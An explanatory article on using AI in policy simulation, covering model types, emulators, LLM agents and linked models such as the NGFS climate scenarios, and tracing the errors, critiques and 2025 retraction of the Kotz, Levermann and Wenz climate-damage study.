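# AI-assisted simulation of policy consequences: explainability, human oversight and false precision

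## What a policy simulation is and where AI comes in

A policy simulation uses a computer model, usually run many times, to estimate what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Finance ministries run these models before a budget to see which households would gain or lose, and climate advisers run them to compare carbon prices. Such simulations predate the current wave of AI by decades, but machine learning and large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) can now speed up some of these models, fill them with simulated people, write their code and summarise their output. Whether officials should trust the resulting estimates more or less than the old ones remains an open question.

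### Models, parameters and runs

A model, in this sense, is a set of equations or rules, in the form of a computer program, that stands for some part of the world. Take an invented example: a government is considering a levy on nitrogen fertiliser in order to clean up its rivers. One small piece of a model for the levy might be the equation

Q = Q₀ × (P / P₀)^(−e)

where Q₀ is the amount of fertiliser farmers buy at today's price P₀, Q is the amount they would buy at the new price P, and e measures how strongly they respond to price. The number e is a parameter, which means that somebody has to estimate or assume it. If e is zero, farmers pay the levy and change nothing, and the rivers stay as they are. If e is large, the levy cuts fertiliser use sharply and raises little money. Statisticians can estimate e from past purchases, but those purchases may come from years in which the price never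 moved as far as the levy would move it.

A run is one execution of the program with one set of inputs. A policy simulation needs at least two runs, one with the policy and one without, and the estimated effect is the difference between them. Serious studies may need thousands, because analysts vary the parameters to see how much the estimate changes. That takes a lot of computing time when a single run lasts hours or days.

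### Five families of model

Analysts use *microsimulation* to estimate, for example, which households would gain or lose if a government ended a limit on child-related benefits. They take a survey of real households, apply the current and new tax and benefit rules to each one, and add up the differences, weighting each household by the number of similar households in the population. *Policy impact assessment*, from the British microsimulation centre CeMPA, covers a UK budget package that combines the end of the two-child limit (which restricted some benefits to a family's first two children), higher taxes on dividends, and threshold freezes until April 2031. The method gives fine detail about who gains, but in its simplest form it assumes that nobody works less, saves more or moves house in response.

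*Computable general equilibrium* models leave out much of that household detail but include the connections between markets. They can estimate, for example, how a tariff on imported steel would affect wages and output in other industries. The modeller writes equations for how households, firms and the government buy and sell, and the computer searches for a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once, first without the tariff and then with it. The simplest versions compare only these two equilibria and leave out the years in between, when workers in car factories are looking for new jobs.

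*System dynamics* models how a system changes over time, representing it as stocks and the flows that fill and drain them. Suppose a health ministry pays for more nurse training places and wants to know when hospital waiting lists would shrink. The list next month equals the list this month, plus referrals, minus treatments. Treatments depend on the number of nurses, but new nurses arrive only after years of training, and existing ones may quit if the workload grows in the meantime. Delays and feedback loops like these can make a list lengthen before it shortens. A limitation is that the model treats everyone in a stock as more or less the same.

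An *agent-based* model does not make that assumption. The program contains many people or firms, each with its own rules, and lets them interact, so it suits a question like whether subsidised heat pumps would spread along a street because neighbours copy one another. A peer-reviewed collection by Ahrweiler and Gilbert (2026), *Participatory modelling and simulation to improve Ai-based Public services*, applies simulations, most of them agent-based, to issues on national policy agendas. Modellers can include imitation or panic in an agent-based model, but they have to choose the rules of behaviour, and two plausible sets of rules can give quite different results.

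*Integrated assessment* models link the economy to the climate, and governments have used them to assess what carbon price would be worth its cost. In a common version, economic output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. A damage function, an equation that converts a physical change such as warming into an economic loss, determines the size of that reduction. The results depend heavily on this equation, but the evidence for it is weakest at the temperatures that matter most, because no modern economy has experienced them.

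The fertiliser levy doesn't fit neatly into any of the first four families. Estimating how much less fertiliser farmers would buy takes an economic model, and estimating how much less nitrate would reach the rivers takes a model of soil and water. Yields might also fall and food prices rise, and estimating the effect on poor households would take microsimulation. Any one of these models used alone would make the levy look like a pure gain for rivers or a pure loss for farmers. Policies like this need a cross-domain model, which is a model or chain of models that carries effects between society, ecosystems and the economy. Integrated assessment models are the best-known example, though one that joins a climate model to an economic model would be of little use for studying river nitrate.

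### Forecasts and conditional scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. In *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, analyses 200 government uses of AI, including a tool that predicts slippery roads in Belgium and another that predicts wildfires in Alberta. People who use such tools can find out fairly quickly how accurate they are by checking, for example, whether a road froze.

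Most policy simulations produce conditional scenarios, which are claims about what would follow *if* a government adopted a policy and *if* a list of assumptions held. CeMPA kept its economic assumptions the same with and without the budget measures, and fixed the poverty line at its baseline level for each year, so that any difference came from policy alone. If a recession followed and poverty rose, the estimate could still be right, because it was an estimate of how much worse things would have been without the measures. Holding these assumptions fixed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a policy, but it makes a bad model hard to detect, since nobody can observe the same country in the same years without the policy.

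Officials also use "scenario" more loosely, to mean a storyline with no model behind it. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane) reports that the UK Government Office for Science published five plausible AI futures for departments to test their plans against. These futures are neither forecasts nor estimates of any policy's effects.

### The four jobs of AI

The first use of AI is to stand in for a slow model. If a river model takes a day per run and analysts need ten thousand runs, they can run it a few hundred times, train a fast approximation (an emulator) on the results, and use the emulator for the rest. At best, the emulator reproduces the slow model, including its mistakes, and it is less reliable when a policy pushes the inputs outside the range of the training runs.

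AI can also simulate people. In older agent-based models, a programmer writes the rule for how a farmer decides. With an LLM agent, a large language model receives a description of the farmer and the levy and generates the decision. The persona tool in GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* already applies a similar idea to public communications.

A program can also search for good policies by proposing one, scoring it, and repeatedly changing it, keeping each change that improves the score. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, describes trying a version of this with a language model. Virtual stakeholders criticised a draft and suggested improvements, the language model kept the ideas that better satisfied the overall requirements, and the process was repeated with the new draft. RAND judged the resulting strategy for tackling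 violent crime more detailed and better aligned with evidence than the answer to a plain request. It also called the exercise a very small pilot whose drafts are fit only to start a discussion. That caution seems right, because the process as RAND describes it relies on feedback from simulated stakeholders and has no model of crime to estimate whether a strategy would reduce violence.

Finally, language models can turn an official's question into simulation code, choose the inputs, run the simulation, and summarise the results in a paragraph for a minister. This use may spread fastest because it seems to need no specialist modelling team, but it also adds a layer between the minister and the simulation's assumptions.

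### Explainability, human oversight and false precision

Explainability is the degree to which people who did not build a model can find out which data, assumptions and steps produced a result, and what change would have produced a different one. A black box model has little explainability because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or readily understand how it works.

Human oversight means having people with the knowledge, time and authority to question, correct or reject a model's advice. An official who approves a result late on the night before a budget has the authority but may lack both the knowledge and the time.

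False precision means stating a result more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence allows. If a ministry announced a loss of 41,300 jobs when its evidence was consistent with anything from 10,000 to 90,000, that would be false precision, even if 41,300 was exactly what the program printed.

### The case for using AI in policymaking

Advocates tend to start from how governments make policy now. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) recalls that in Downing Street she more than once watched four men from the same school settle a policy overnight for announcement in the morning. Her example of a costly failure is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion probation reform that the UK Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The contracts paid private companies by results, but reoffending data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute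 it to individual providers. The Ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

Gilbert attributes failures like this to questions that nobody asked. A supporter of simulation could fairly add that building a model forces people to ask some of those questions, because a modeller cannot write the equation for the payments without finding out when the data arrive. However, the Ministry did have a figure for the benefits, and that did not prevent the failure.

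Another argument for simulation is that evidence about a policy often arrives after the decision to expand it. Alliancy's *L'IA promet d'accélérer l'évaluation des réformes, les données françaises freinent encore* describes a French trial of job support in about 300 vocational schools, which began in 2020. When the scheme went national in 2025, researchers did not yet have all the results because they were still waiting for data on what became of the pupils. If evaluation is that slow, even a rough estimate beforehand has some value. But modellers need the same kind of records to set their parameters, and faster software does not give them access to those records.

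RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) argues that governments have missed opportunities by treating housing, health and environmental problems separately. In its hypothetical example, an official is considering low-income housing on the east side of a county. The software compares plans, budgets and forecast climate risks, then recommends flood protection, support services and additional sites. Residents object that the estimate of housing need overlooks the county's many domestic workers, and the software revises its recommendations. The example is a reasonable picture of how such a system should work, though even here the software depends on residents to find the omission.

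The most solid argument for AI-assisted simulation is probably the modest one that it extends the reach of policy analysis. PolicyEngine, a non-governmental group, builds open-source microsimulation tools that people outside a finance ministry can use. Its funder, the Nuffield Foundation, says in *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* that no existing analysis quantifies how local variation in council tax support, including England's 313 separate schemes, affects poverty rates and household budgets. The project also aims to analyse budgets overnight for each of the UK's 650 parliamentary constituencies. Tax and benefit rules are written down, and a computer can apply them to any household, so much of the work is calculation and comparatively little is guesswork about behaviour.

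Other advocates claim more. The economist Serguei Maliar, in Tuoi Tre News' *AI offers new approach to solving complex economic problems* (2026), says AI can simulate problems that traditional economic models struggle with, and so could help produce policies that better fit real conditions. Van de Laar, in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, suggests that simulating the options can replace intuition with evidence and take some of the politics out of the choice. The claim about politics looks doubtful, because someone still has to decide whether cleaner rivers are worth higher bread prices. Van de Laar herself writes that human policymakers, unlike AI, can decide what is fair and be held accountable.

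### What governments used in 2025 and 2026

Most government AI is not used for simulation. In the OECD sample, public-facing services and internal operations dominate, and support for policymaking is less common. The OECD found mostly isolated pilots in policy evaluation, public financial management and regulation. About 15 per cent of the cases aimed at better forecasting. These include some efforts to simulate alternatives, but the example given is Helsinki's use of UrbanistAI, which generates pictures of what streets would look like without cars. The pictures help public meetings but do not estimate what would happen to traffic or shop takings. Germany's Federal Statistical Office comes closer to simulation because it is exploring AI that finds the relevant passages in a legal text and predicts the cost of compliance.

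The OECD warns that its sample does not generalise to all government AI. The sample may also undercount older tools, which officials suggested to the OECD have become so ordinary that nobody reports them as AI any more. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gives a much higher figure, citing OECD surveys as finding that over 60 per cent of member governments already use AI in policy analysis, forecasting and service design. That figure combines three activities and might include governments with only a single trial. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes adoption in policy evaluation as limited, with most applications still experimental.

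Officials increasingly use AI to sort and summarise text. When the UK reviewed its water sector in 2025, an in-house tool named Consult grouped more than 50,000 submissions into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. These figures come from the government and are reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which also describes similar work elsewhere. The Italian Senate clusters overlapping amendments, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies classifies legislative material, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of explanatory notes, so far only as a proof of concept.

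Evidence synthesis is at an earlier stage. The UK innovation charity Nesta has piloted Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises policy research. The pilots covered several government departments, including the health department (40 users) and the Cabinet Office (10 users), according to *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026). One user in the health department said the tool saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. Consult and Policy Atlas may well improve the information that goes into a decision, but neither estimates what a policy would do.

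The best-documented government case of AI inside an actual policy simulation is a pilot. HM Treasury's transparency record *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (December 2024) describes PolicyEngine's model of the tax and benefit system. Machine learning is used here to correct the data, which is none of the four jobs above. The household survey behind most British microsimulation contains too few high earners, and people under-report some kinds of income. PolicyEngine's program merges several years of the survey and duplicates the households. It then uses a random forest (a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees), trained on tax records, to give the copies more realistic incomes. Next it adjusts the weight on each household, step by step, to bring the totals closer to official statistics. Finally, it adds details such as wealth and spending from other surveys and updates the figures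 to the year analysts want to study.

Treasury analysts compared the results with those of IGOTM, the department's existing model, which uses only the available data. For National Insurance, a tax on earnings, almost 60 per cent of the data points agreed to within 0.5 per cent, which the Treasury called very accurate. The income tax results were less promising, probably because the analysts had trouble finding comparable variables. The analysts did not evaluate the random forest directly. Agreement with an established model gives some reassurance that the code works, but it cannot show that the repaired data are better, because the two models' results should differ where the repair matters most, such as among high earners.

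The record lists the tool's phase as "Beta/Pilot" and states that the Treasury "does not currently use PolicyEngine", but the Nuffield Foundation writes that PolicyEngine's tools are "now used within government". Both could be true, since the record covers one department at one date and Nuffield names no department. On this evidence, the Treasury still uses the older model for routine simulation, and nobody has documented a decision that depended on the newer one.

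*Digital (t)winning*, published in the Australian policy journal *The Policymaker*, proposes that governments move such tools from pilots to routine use by running them in parallel with existing procedures, comparing the performance of the two over several years, and involving administrative lawyers from the start. The Treasury's comparison with IGOTM was a small exercise of this sort, although it used another model as the benchmark, not what later happened to real households.

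## Framing the decision and linking models across domains

When Treasury analysts compared PolicyEngine's model with their own, they checked whether the two models gave matching results for the quantities people had chosen to calculate. People make that choice before modelling starts, and later checks rarely catch a mistake in it because no run produces a number for an outcome the modellers left out.

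### Writing the decision down

RAND has a scheme for recording these choices, called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which affect the outcome but lie outside the government's control. L stands for levers, the options open to the government. R stands for relationships, the assumed links that turn levers and uncertainties into outcomes, which in a computer model are the equations. M stands for measures, the outcomes by which people will judge the options. It makes more sense to start with the decision, then the measures and levers, and leave the relationships until last than to follow the order of the letters, because nobody can tell which equations a model needs before knowing what it has to calculate.

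For the invented fertiliser levy, the record might look like this:

| | What it covers | The levy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who chooses, and by when | Whether ministers put a levy in next year's budget |
| M | Outcomes that matter | Nitrate in rivers, farm income, rural jobs, food prices for poor households, revenue |
| L | Options | A levy that raises the price by 20%, a larger levy, a limit on nitrogen per hectare, no change |
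| X | Uncertainties | Rainfall, the price of natural gas (a raw material for nitrogen fertiliser), how strongly farmers respond to price |
| R | Assumed relationships | Price affects fertiliser use; use affects nitrate and farm income; farm income affects jobs |

The choice of what to measure can determine the answer before any modelling begins. If the ministry measures only nitrate, a larger levy will score better than a smaller one as long as farmers respond to price at all, and running the simulation more times would not change that. Adding rural jobs gives the ministry something to weigh against nitrate. The nitrate-only results could still be accurate, so the omission is hard to spot from the results alone.

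In climate economics, the best policy can depend as much on how the damage from warming is divided between rich and poor as on discounting, which is how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Economists had argued for years over whether William Nordhaus's discounting was right or the much lower discounting in the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government. The integrated assessment model RICE divides the world into regions but ignores differences between rich and poor people within each one. A variant called NICE includes them. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* describes how Dennig and colleagues used NICE to vary who bears the damage, starting from Nordhaus's assumptions about inequality and discounting. If damage falls in inverse proportion to income, so that the poor lose most, the best policy under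 those assumptions cuts emissions as much as RICE recommends with the Stern Review's discounting.

Adding poor people to the model did not produce this result by itself. When the modellers assumed that damage and the cost of cutting emissions were both proportional to consumption, NICE and RICE led to nearly the same policy recommendations. So the list of measures needs to include who loses, and someone then has to find evidence of how much they lose.

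### One-way and two-way links

In a one-way link, one model's output becomes the next model's input, with no feedback to the first. Here is the part of the levy's chain from price to jobs, with a central value and a range for each parameter. All the numbers are invented.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in fertiliser price | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Demand elasticity (change in use for each 1% rise in price) | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
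| **Fall in fertiliser use** | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Farm income lost for each 1% fall in use | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| **Farm income lost** | 0.4% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Jobs lost for each 1% of farm income lost | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| **Jobs lost** | 16 | 240 | 960 |

The central column is 20 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 240 jobs. The elasticity varies threefold, the income effect fivefold and the jobs effect fourfold, and these ranges multiply, so the highest answer is 60 times the lowest. If each team passes on only its central figure, the last model gives 240 without a range. The extremes occur only if all three parameters are at the same end of their ranges. Judging how likely that is requires Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the chain many times with randomly drawn parameters.

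Even the central figure depends on the choice of equation. Multiplying 20 by 0.4 assumes the farmers' response is linear. The curved demand equation Q = Q₀ × (P / P₀)^(−e), with e at 0.4, gives a fall in use of about 7 per cent and a loss of 211 jobs. Neither equation is wrong, but two teams that used the same elasticity in different equations would disagree by 29 jobs and might need some time to find the reason.

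A two-way link also carries effects back. If farmers use less fertiliser, harvests shrink and crop prices rise, which makes some of the fertiliser worth buying again. Suppose, as another invented figure, that each 1 per cent fall in use raises crop prices enough to restore a quarter of a per cent. The farm model starts with a fall of 8 per cent. The resulting rise in crop prices reduces this to 6, but a fall of 6 raises prices by less, so the next result is 6.5, then 6.4, where it settles. With the other parameters unchanged, the loss is 192 jobs, and it would be smaller if the model also included farmers' gains from the higher crop prices. Two-way links take more computing than one-way links because the models have to run repeatedly until the results stop changing, and if the feedback is strong enough, this procedure never settles.

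Feedback can matter much more than in this example. *Investment incentive reduced by climate damages can be restored by optimal policy* models an economy under unmitigated climate change and finds income losses totalling $104 trillion over time. Direct damage from warming accounts for 60 per cent of the losses. Another 21 per cent arises because an economy with less income has less to invest, and 19 per cent because investors who expect lower returns choose to invest less. A one-way link that subtracted direct damage from an otherwise unchanged economy would miss about two-fifths of the total.

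### A chain in use by central banks

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios, which banks and their regulators use to test how they would cope with warming or with policies against it. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of models behind these scenarios. Three integrated assessment models use the same population and GDP projections to calculate energy use, emissions and carbon prices under each policy. MAGICC, a simple climate model, then estimates global temperatures from the emissions, and other tools use those temperatures to estimate local hazards and economic losses. Finally, NiGEM, a model of the world's national economies, takes energy use, carbon revenues and climate losses as inputs and estimates the wider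 effects on the economy.

Most of these links run one way, and the modellers have made adjustments to fill some of the gaps. The integrated assessment models work with large regions, so an algorithm estimates results for each country by blending the country's past trend into its region's path. Where an integrated assessment model lacks a feedback from energy to GDP, the modellers adjust its GDP path afterwards to resemble the paths of models that have one. Only the "integrated" run of REMIND-MAgPIE lets climate damage alter the energy transition.

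The three integrated assessment models also differ in how much foresight decision-makers have, which is perfect in two and limited in the third, GCAM. Running all three is a reasonable way to show how much this matters, but a bank that takes its energy prices from one and its carbon prices from another would be combining incompatible projections.

### Where links go wrong

The most mundane fault is a mismatch of units. Suppose the farm model outputs tonnes of fertiliser and the river model takes tonnes of nitrogen as input. The program would still run, but if the fertiliser were urea, which is 46 per cent nitrogen by weight, the simulated rivers would receive more than twice the nitrogen they should.

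Differing time steps cause subtler problems. A farm model usually works in years and a river model in days, so someone has to divide the annual total into daily amounts. Dividing it evenly would miss the wet week in spring when farmers have just fertilised and rain washes much of the nitrate off the fields. Models also become inconsistent when their owners update them at different times. The NGFS's Phase V scenarios came out in 2024, but as Ju and colleagues acknowledge, the estimated losses from droughts, heatwaves, cyclones and floods were still based on the Phase IV scenarios of 2023. Better drought and heat indicators followed in 2025, but nobody has yet run them through NiGEM.

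Linked models may also divide the world into different regions. Farm statistics usually follow administrative boundaries and rivers do not, so an analyst has to divide each county's fertiliser between catchments. Averaging over a large area can also bias the answer. For example, a damage function might make loss proportional to the square of warming. If half the world warms by 1°C and the other half by 3°C, their losses are proportional to 1 and 9, which average 5. Using the average warming of 2°C gives 4, which understates the loss by a fifth. *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (Estrada, Tol and Botzen, 2023) tested this with estimates of real damage and found that ignoring the geography of warming produces large downward biases. It concluded that global mean temperature is not an adequate summary of warming for estimating its cost.

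Double counting occurs when two models include the same effect under different names. In the levy example, the analyst needs to know where the figure of 0.3 per cent of farm income came from. If researchers estimated it from years when fertiliser was expensive, it already includes the farmers' higher bills, and subtracting the levy payments from income as well would count them twice. If it came from field trials of reduced fertiliser, it covers only the lost yield, and the analyst should subtract the payments too. The NGFS (2024) faced the same risk when it adopted a new damage function that included extreme daily rainfall. It already had a separate estimate for floods and other disasters, so it told users to stop adding the two together.

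### How researchers build damage functions

There are two main ways of building a damage function. A bottom-up approach models one hazard at a time, such as river floods, by estimating which buildings would be under water and what they are worth. It shows how the loss comes about but misses any hazard that isn't modelled. A top-down approach uses statistics to estimate how GDP responded to past weather, and applies the same response to the future. It captures many kinds of damage at once but doesn't separate them. Ju and colleagues point out that it also leaves out sea-level rise, harm that markets do not record, future adaptation, and extremes without precedent in the data.

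Top-down estimates are very sensitive to how long the damage lasts. Suppose a step up in temperature cuts annual growth by half a percentage point. If the effect lasts one year, the economy ends up about 0.5 per cent smaller than it would have been. If it lasts ten years, the economy is about 5 per cent smaller, and if growth never recovers, the gap keeps widening. These cases are hard to tell apart, even with decades of data, because many other things affect growth. Ju and colleagues call persistence an unresolved question.

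### The Kotz, Levermann and Wenz study

In April 2024 the journal *Nature* published a top-down study by three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, used data from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years, where most earlier studies had used whole countries. They included daily temperature swings and several measures of rainfall as well as average temperature. In outline, they fitted an equation of this form:

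growth = β₀ × (temperature change this year) + β₁ × (temperature change last year) + … + similar terms for the other climate variables + controls + error

The equation included terms for up to ten past years, known as lags, to estimate how long an effect lasts. The researchers then fed projections from climate models into the fitted equation. The method, linear regression, is much older than machine learning, and neither the study nor its failure involved AI.

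The paper's main result was that the world economy was committed to an income reduction of 19 per cent within 26 years, with a likely range of 11 to 29 per cent. "Committed" meant that the loss would occur whatever happened to emissions from then on. The loss was relative to a world without further climate change, so people could still be richer than today. Kotz and colleagues also put the damage at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. The title of PIK's press release, *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024), gave the loss in dollars. The likely range of $19 trillion to $59 trillion came further down, along with a loss of up to 60 per cent by 2100.

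The NGFS built the study's damage function into its Phase V scenarios in November 2024. Its estimated loss of world GDP in 2050 rose from 2 to 7 per cent if the world reached net zero emissions by mid-century, and from 5 to 15 per cent under current policies. The estimates rose even though the NGFS also switched from pessimistic settings to median ones. It had used the pessimistic settings in earlier phases to compensate for a damage function that probably underestimated losses. The NGFS attributed most of the increase to the persistence of climate shocks, which the study's regression represents with lags.

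The overview of Phase V warned of wide confidence intervals and listed what the estimates left out, including tipping points and migration. It also credited the new function with "enhanced comprehensiveness and robustness". PIK is one of the institutes that build the NGFS scenarios, though none of the study's three authors is among the 19 people named on Ju and colleagues' note.

### Two critiques

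Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang wrote the first critique, which *Nature* published in August 2025. According to the Daily Herald, they removed one country at a time from the data and repeated the calculation. The result barely changed until they removed Uzbekistan. Without it, The Daily Climate reports, the projected loss fell from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100.

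The Uzbek figures turned out to be absurd. Fergana's *Nature*, an article on the affair from a Central Asian news agency, reports that they showed GDP falling by nearly 90 per cent in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90 per cent in 2010. World Bank data for the country range from a 0.2 per cent decline to 7.7 per cent growth. One small country could sway a global result because a regression of this kind minimises the sum of squared errors. An error of 90 percentage points counts for as much as 900 errors of 3 points, so the fitted equation shifts towards a few extreme values if that reduces their errors even slightly.

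PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the anomaly to a mismatch of units. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and were wrongly converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity rates, which adjust for what money buys in each country. From 2000 the figures came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency, so the switch between sources appeared in the regression data as an economic collapse. This explains the break in 2000, but PIK's account does not mention the jump in 2010. Wenz and Kotz had helped create the regional dataset, named DOSE. *Nature* had already corrected the paper for another unit error in July 2024, because some rows of data showed decimals instead of percentage points.

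Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, raised a different objection in *Matters Arising* (Schötz, 2025). He questioned how much information 1,600 regions contain. Splitting a country into 20 regions gives 20 times the data, but if all 20 boom and slump together for reasons unrelated to weather, the extra rows are nearly copies. He examined the residuals, the part of growth that the fitted equation does not explain, and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. Kotz and colleagues had treated different regions as independent and allowed only for correlation between different years in the same region, where Schötz found almost none.

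In a simple average, n observations with a correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 are worth about 1.5. This formula does not carry over exactly to a regression, but it shows why the original uncertainty ranges were too narrow. When Schötz allowed for the correlations, none of the coefficients on average temperature, the study's most important predictor, was statistically significant. The damage from high emissions became distinguishable from that from low emissions in 2049 in the original analysis, but not before 2100 in his. Schötz claimed that these data do not provide robust evidence of an effect, though one could still exist.

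Pielke (2025) went further in *Too Big to Fail*, calling the study and its use by the NGFS fatally flawed and objecting that its projections used an implausibly extreme emissions scenario. The objection about the scenario has some force against the figure for 2100, but much less against the 19 per cent loss by mid-century, which the study found hardly depended on future emissions.

### Revision, retraction and defence

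The researchers accepted most of the criticism and posted a revised analysis the same month. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, controlled for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The central estimate fell from 18.8 to 17.4 per cent, and the likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 per cent. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) says that the core findings hold. Estimated damage was now five times the cost of limiting warming, down from six. The dollar loss fell proportionally more, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, because the percentage is an average weighted by population and the revision shifted more of the damage towards poorer regions.

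*Nature* decided that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says the authors take full responsibility for the oversight and will submit a new version for peer review.

Deleting Uzbekistan from the original analysis gave a loss of 6 per cent, whereas the revision, which corrected Uzbekistan's data and changed the controls, gave 17 per cent. PIK says that the revised estimate stays within the main uncertainty range when Uzbekistan is removed, but that range now starts at 6 per cent, so the test is easy to pass.

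Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection, because regions in the same economy move together however far apart they are. The authors replied that the correlations decayed with distance. Schötz's figures mostly support him. Regions of the same country have an average correlation of 0.66 when more than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.65 when closer, while regions of different countries show no correlation at the longer distance. The vast majority of distant pairs lie in different countries, so an average over all pairs would decay with distance, which may explain why the two sides describe the same data differently. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) finds something similar between countries. Growth in EU members that do not share a border has an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.15 for neighbouring countries worldwide.

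None of the four changes concerned the lags, which the NGFS had identified as the main reason for its higher losses. Schötz found that the case for using many lags disappears once the correlations are taken into account. Greg Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks and so has an interest in lower estimates, argued that adding up ten years of lagged effects without letting them fade probably exaggerates the damage.

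EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the study. The institute's economists had made their own projections from different data, which did not have the Uzbekistan problem, and their losses agreed with the study's in sign and order of magnitude. They argue that the risk to society is therefore unchanged, and that the study's regional data, wider set of climate variables and treatment of persistence remain advances. The agreement is decent evidence that warming does substantial economic harm, but much weaker evidence for the 17 per cent figure, because 6 per cent could also count as the same order of magnitude. That difference would matter to a bank setting aside capital.

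Another top-down study, *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature*, estimates average losses of 10 per cent of GDP at 3°C of warming, which is more warming than most projections show by 2049. Including variability and extremes when estimating the response to temperature raised its estimate by nearly two percentage points, whereas Kotz and colleagues had reported that their additional climate variables raised losses by about half. Estimates may also be too low. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a scientific review of October 2026 which concludes that earlier work substantially underestimated the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide.

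### What the NGFS did next

After the critiques appeared, the NGFS posted a notice, still on its Phase V scenarios page (NGFS, 2024), saying that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This described the central estimate fairly but omitted the wider range and the remaining objections. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) issued a fuller statement, in which it named both problems and reminded users that its scenarios are not forecasts.

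It also listed the affected results, which followed the links between the models. The faulty damage function had fed into the integrated run of REMIND-MAgPIE, into NiGEM's estimates of gradual climate damage, and from there into the combined estimates of climate and policy costs. The downscaling algorithm had carried the error into the figures for individual countries. Results that covered only the energy transition were unaffected, as were the separate estimates for floods and other disasters. Because the modellers had recorded which outputs depended on which inputs, they could say this on the day, and users did not have to discard the whole set.

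The influence of the faulty numbers on decisions is harder to determine. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists six authorities that have used NGFS scenarios in stress tests, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, but all six used earlier phases.

The NGFS promised to update the method in its next set of scenarios, Phase VI, due at the end of 2026, and to set up a new independent scientific advisory committee to advise on it. PIK is again among the institutes working on the update. As of 23 October 2026, the NGFS publication list included no Phase VI scenarios, and the NGFS did not say in its statement on the retraction which damage function will replace the old one. Until then, a bank that wants an estimate of gradual climate damage can use the Phase V figures, which rest on a retracted paper, or go back to Phase IV, whose damage function the NGFS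 thought likely to understate the losses.

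## Machine-learned emulators, policy search and AI-written models

An analyst can calculate the fertiliser levy's effect on jobs from four numbers, but a realistic river or climate model may take hours to run once. Emulators, which are fast approximations trained on a slow model's runs, remove most of that wait, and language models can do much of the programming. Both can produce wrong numbers while the software appears to work normally.

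### Building an emulator

Suppose the levy's river model takes four hours per run and analysts want 10,000 runs. That is 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years on one computer. If 500 runs are enough to train an emulator, those runs take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, and the emulator can then do the 10,000 evaluations in very little time. Using many computers would shorten either job, but the emulator would still save about 95 per cent of the computing.

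They begin by choosing which inputs to vary and how far. The ranges should cover every levy that ministers might ask about and every plausible value of the uncertain inputs, such as rainfall. The drawback of very wide ranges is that they spread the same 500 runs further apart.

Next the analysts select the training runs. A regular grid is wasteful, since ten inputs with only two values each would need 1,024 runs. A common alternative, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into 500 slices and uses each slice once. The analysts run the slow model at the resulting 500 points and fit a statistical model, often a neural network, that predicts the output from the inputs.

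An emulator can match its training runs almost perfectly and still predict poorly for inputs between them, so the analysts also need held-out runs that are not used in the fitting. A hundred of these would add 400 hours. Checking the errors separately for the conditions that matter most to the decision is useful, because a small average error can hide a large one in wet springs.

The error on held-out runs measures how far the emulator's results are from the slow model's, but the slow model's results also differ from conditions in the real river. A river model might typically miss measured nitrate by 10 per cent, and its emulator might miss the river model by 3 per cent. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 per cent, so reporting only the 3 per cent would be false precision.

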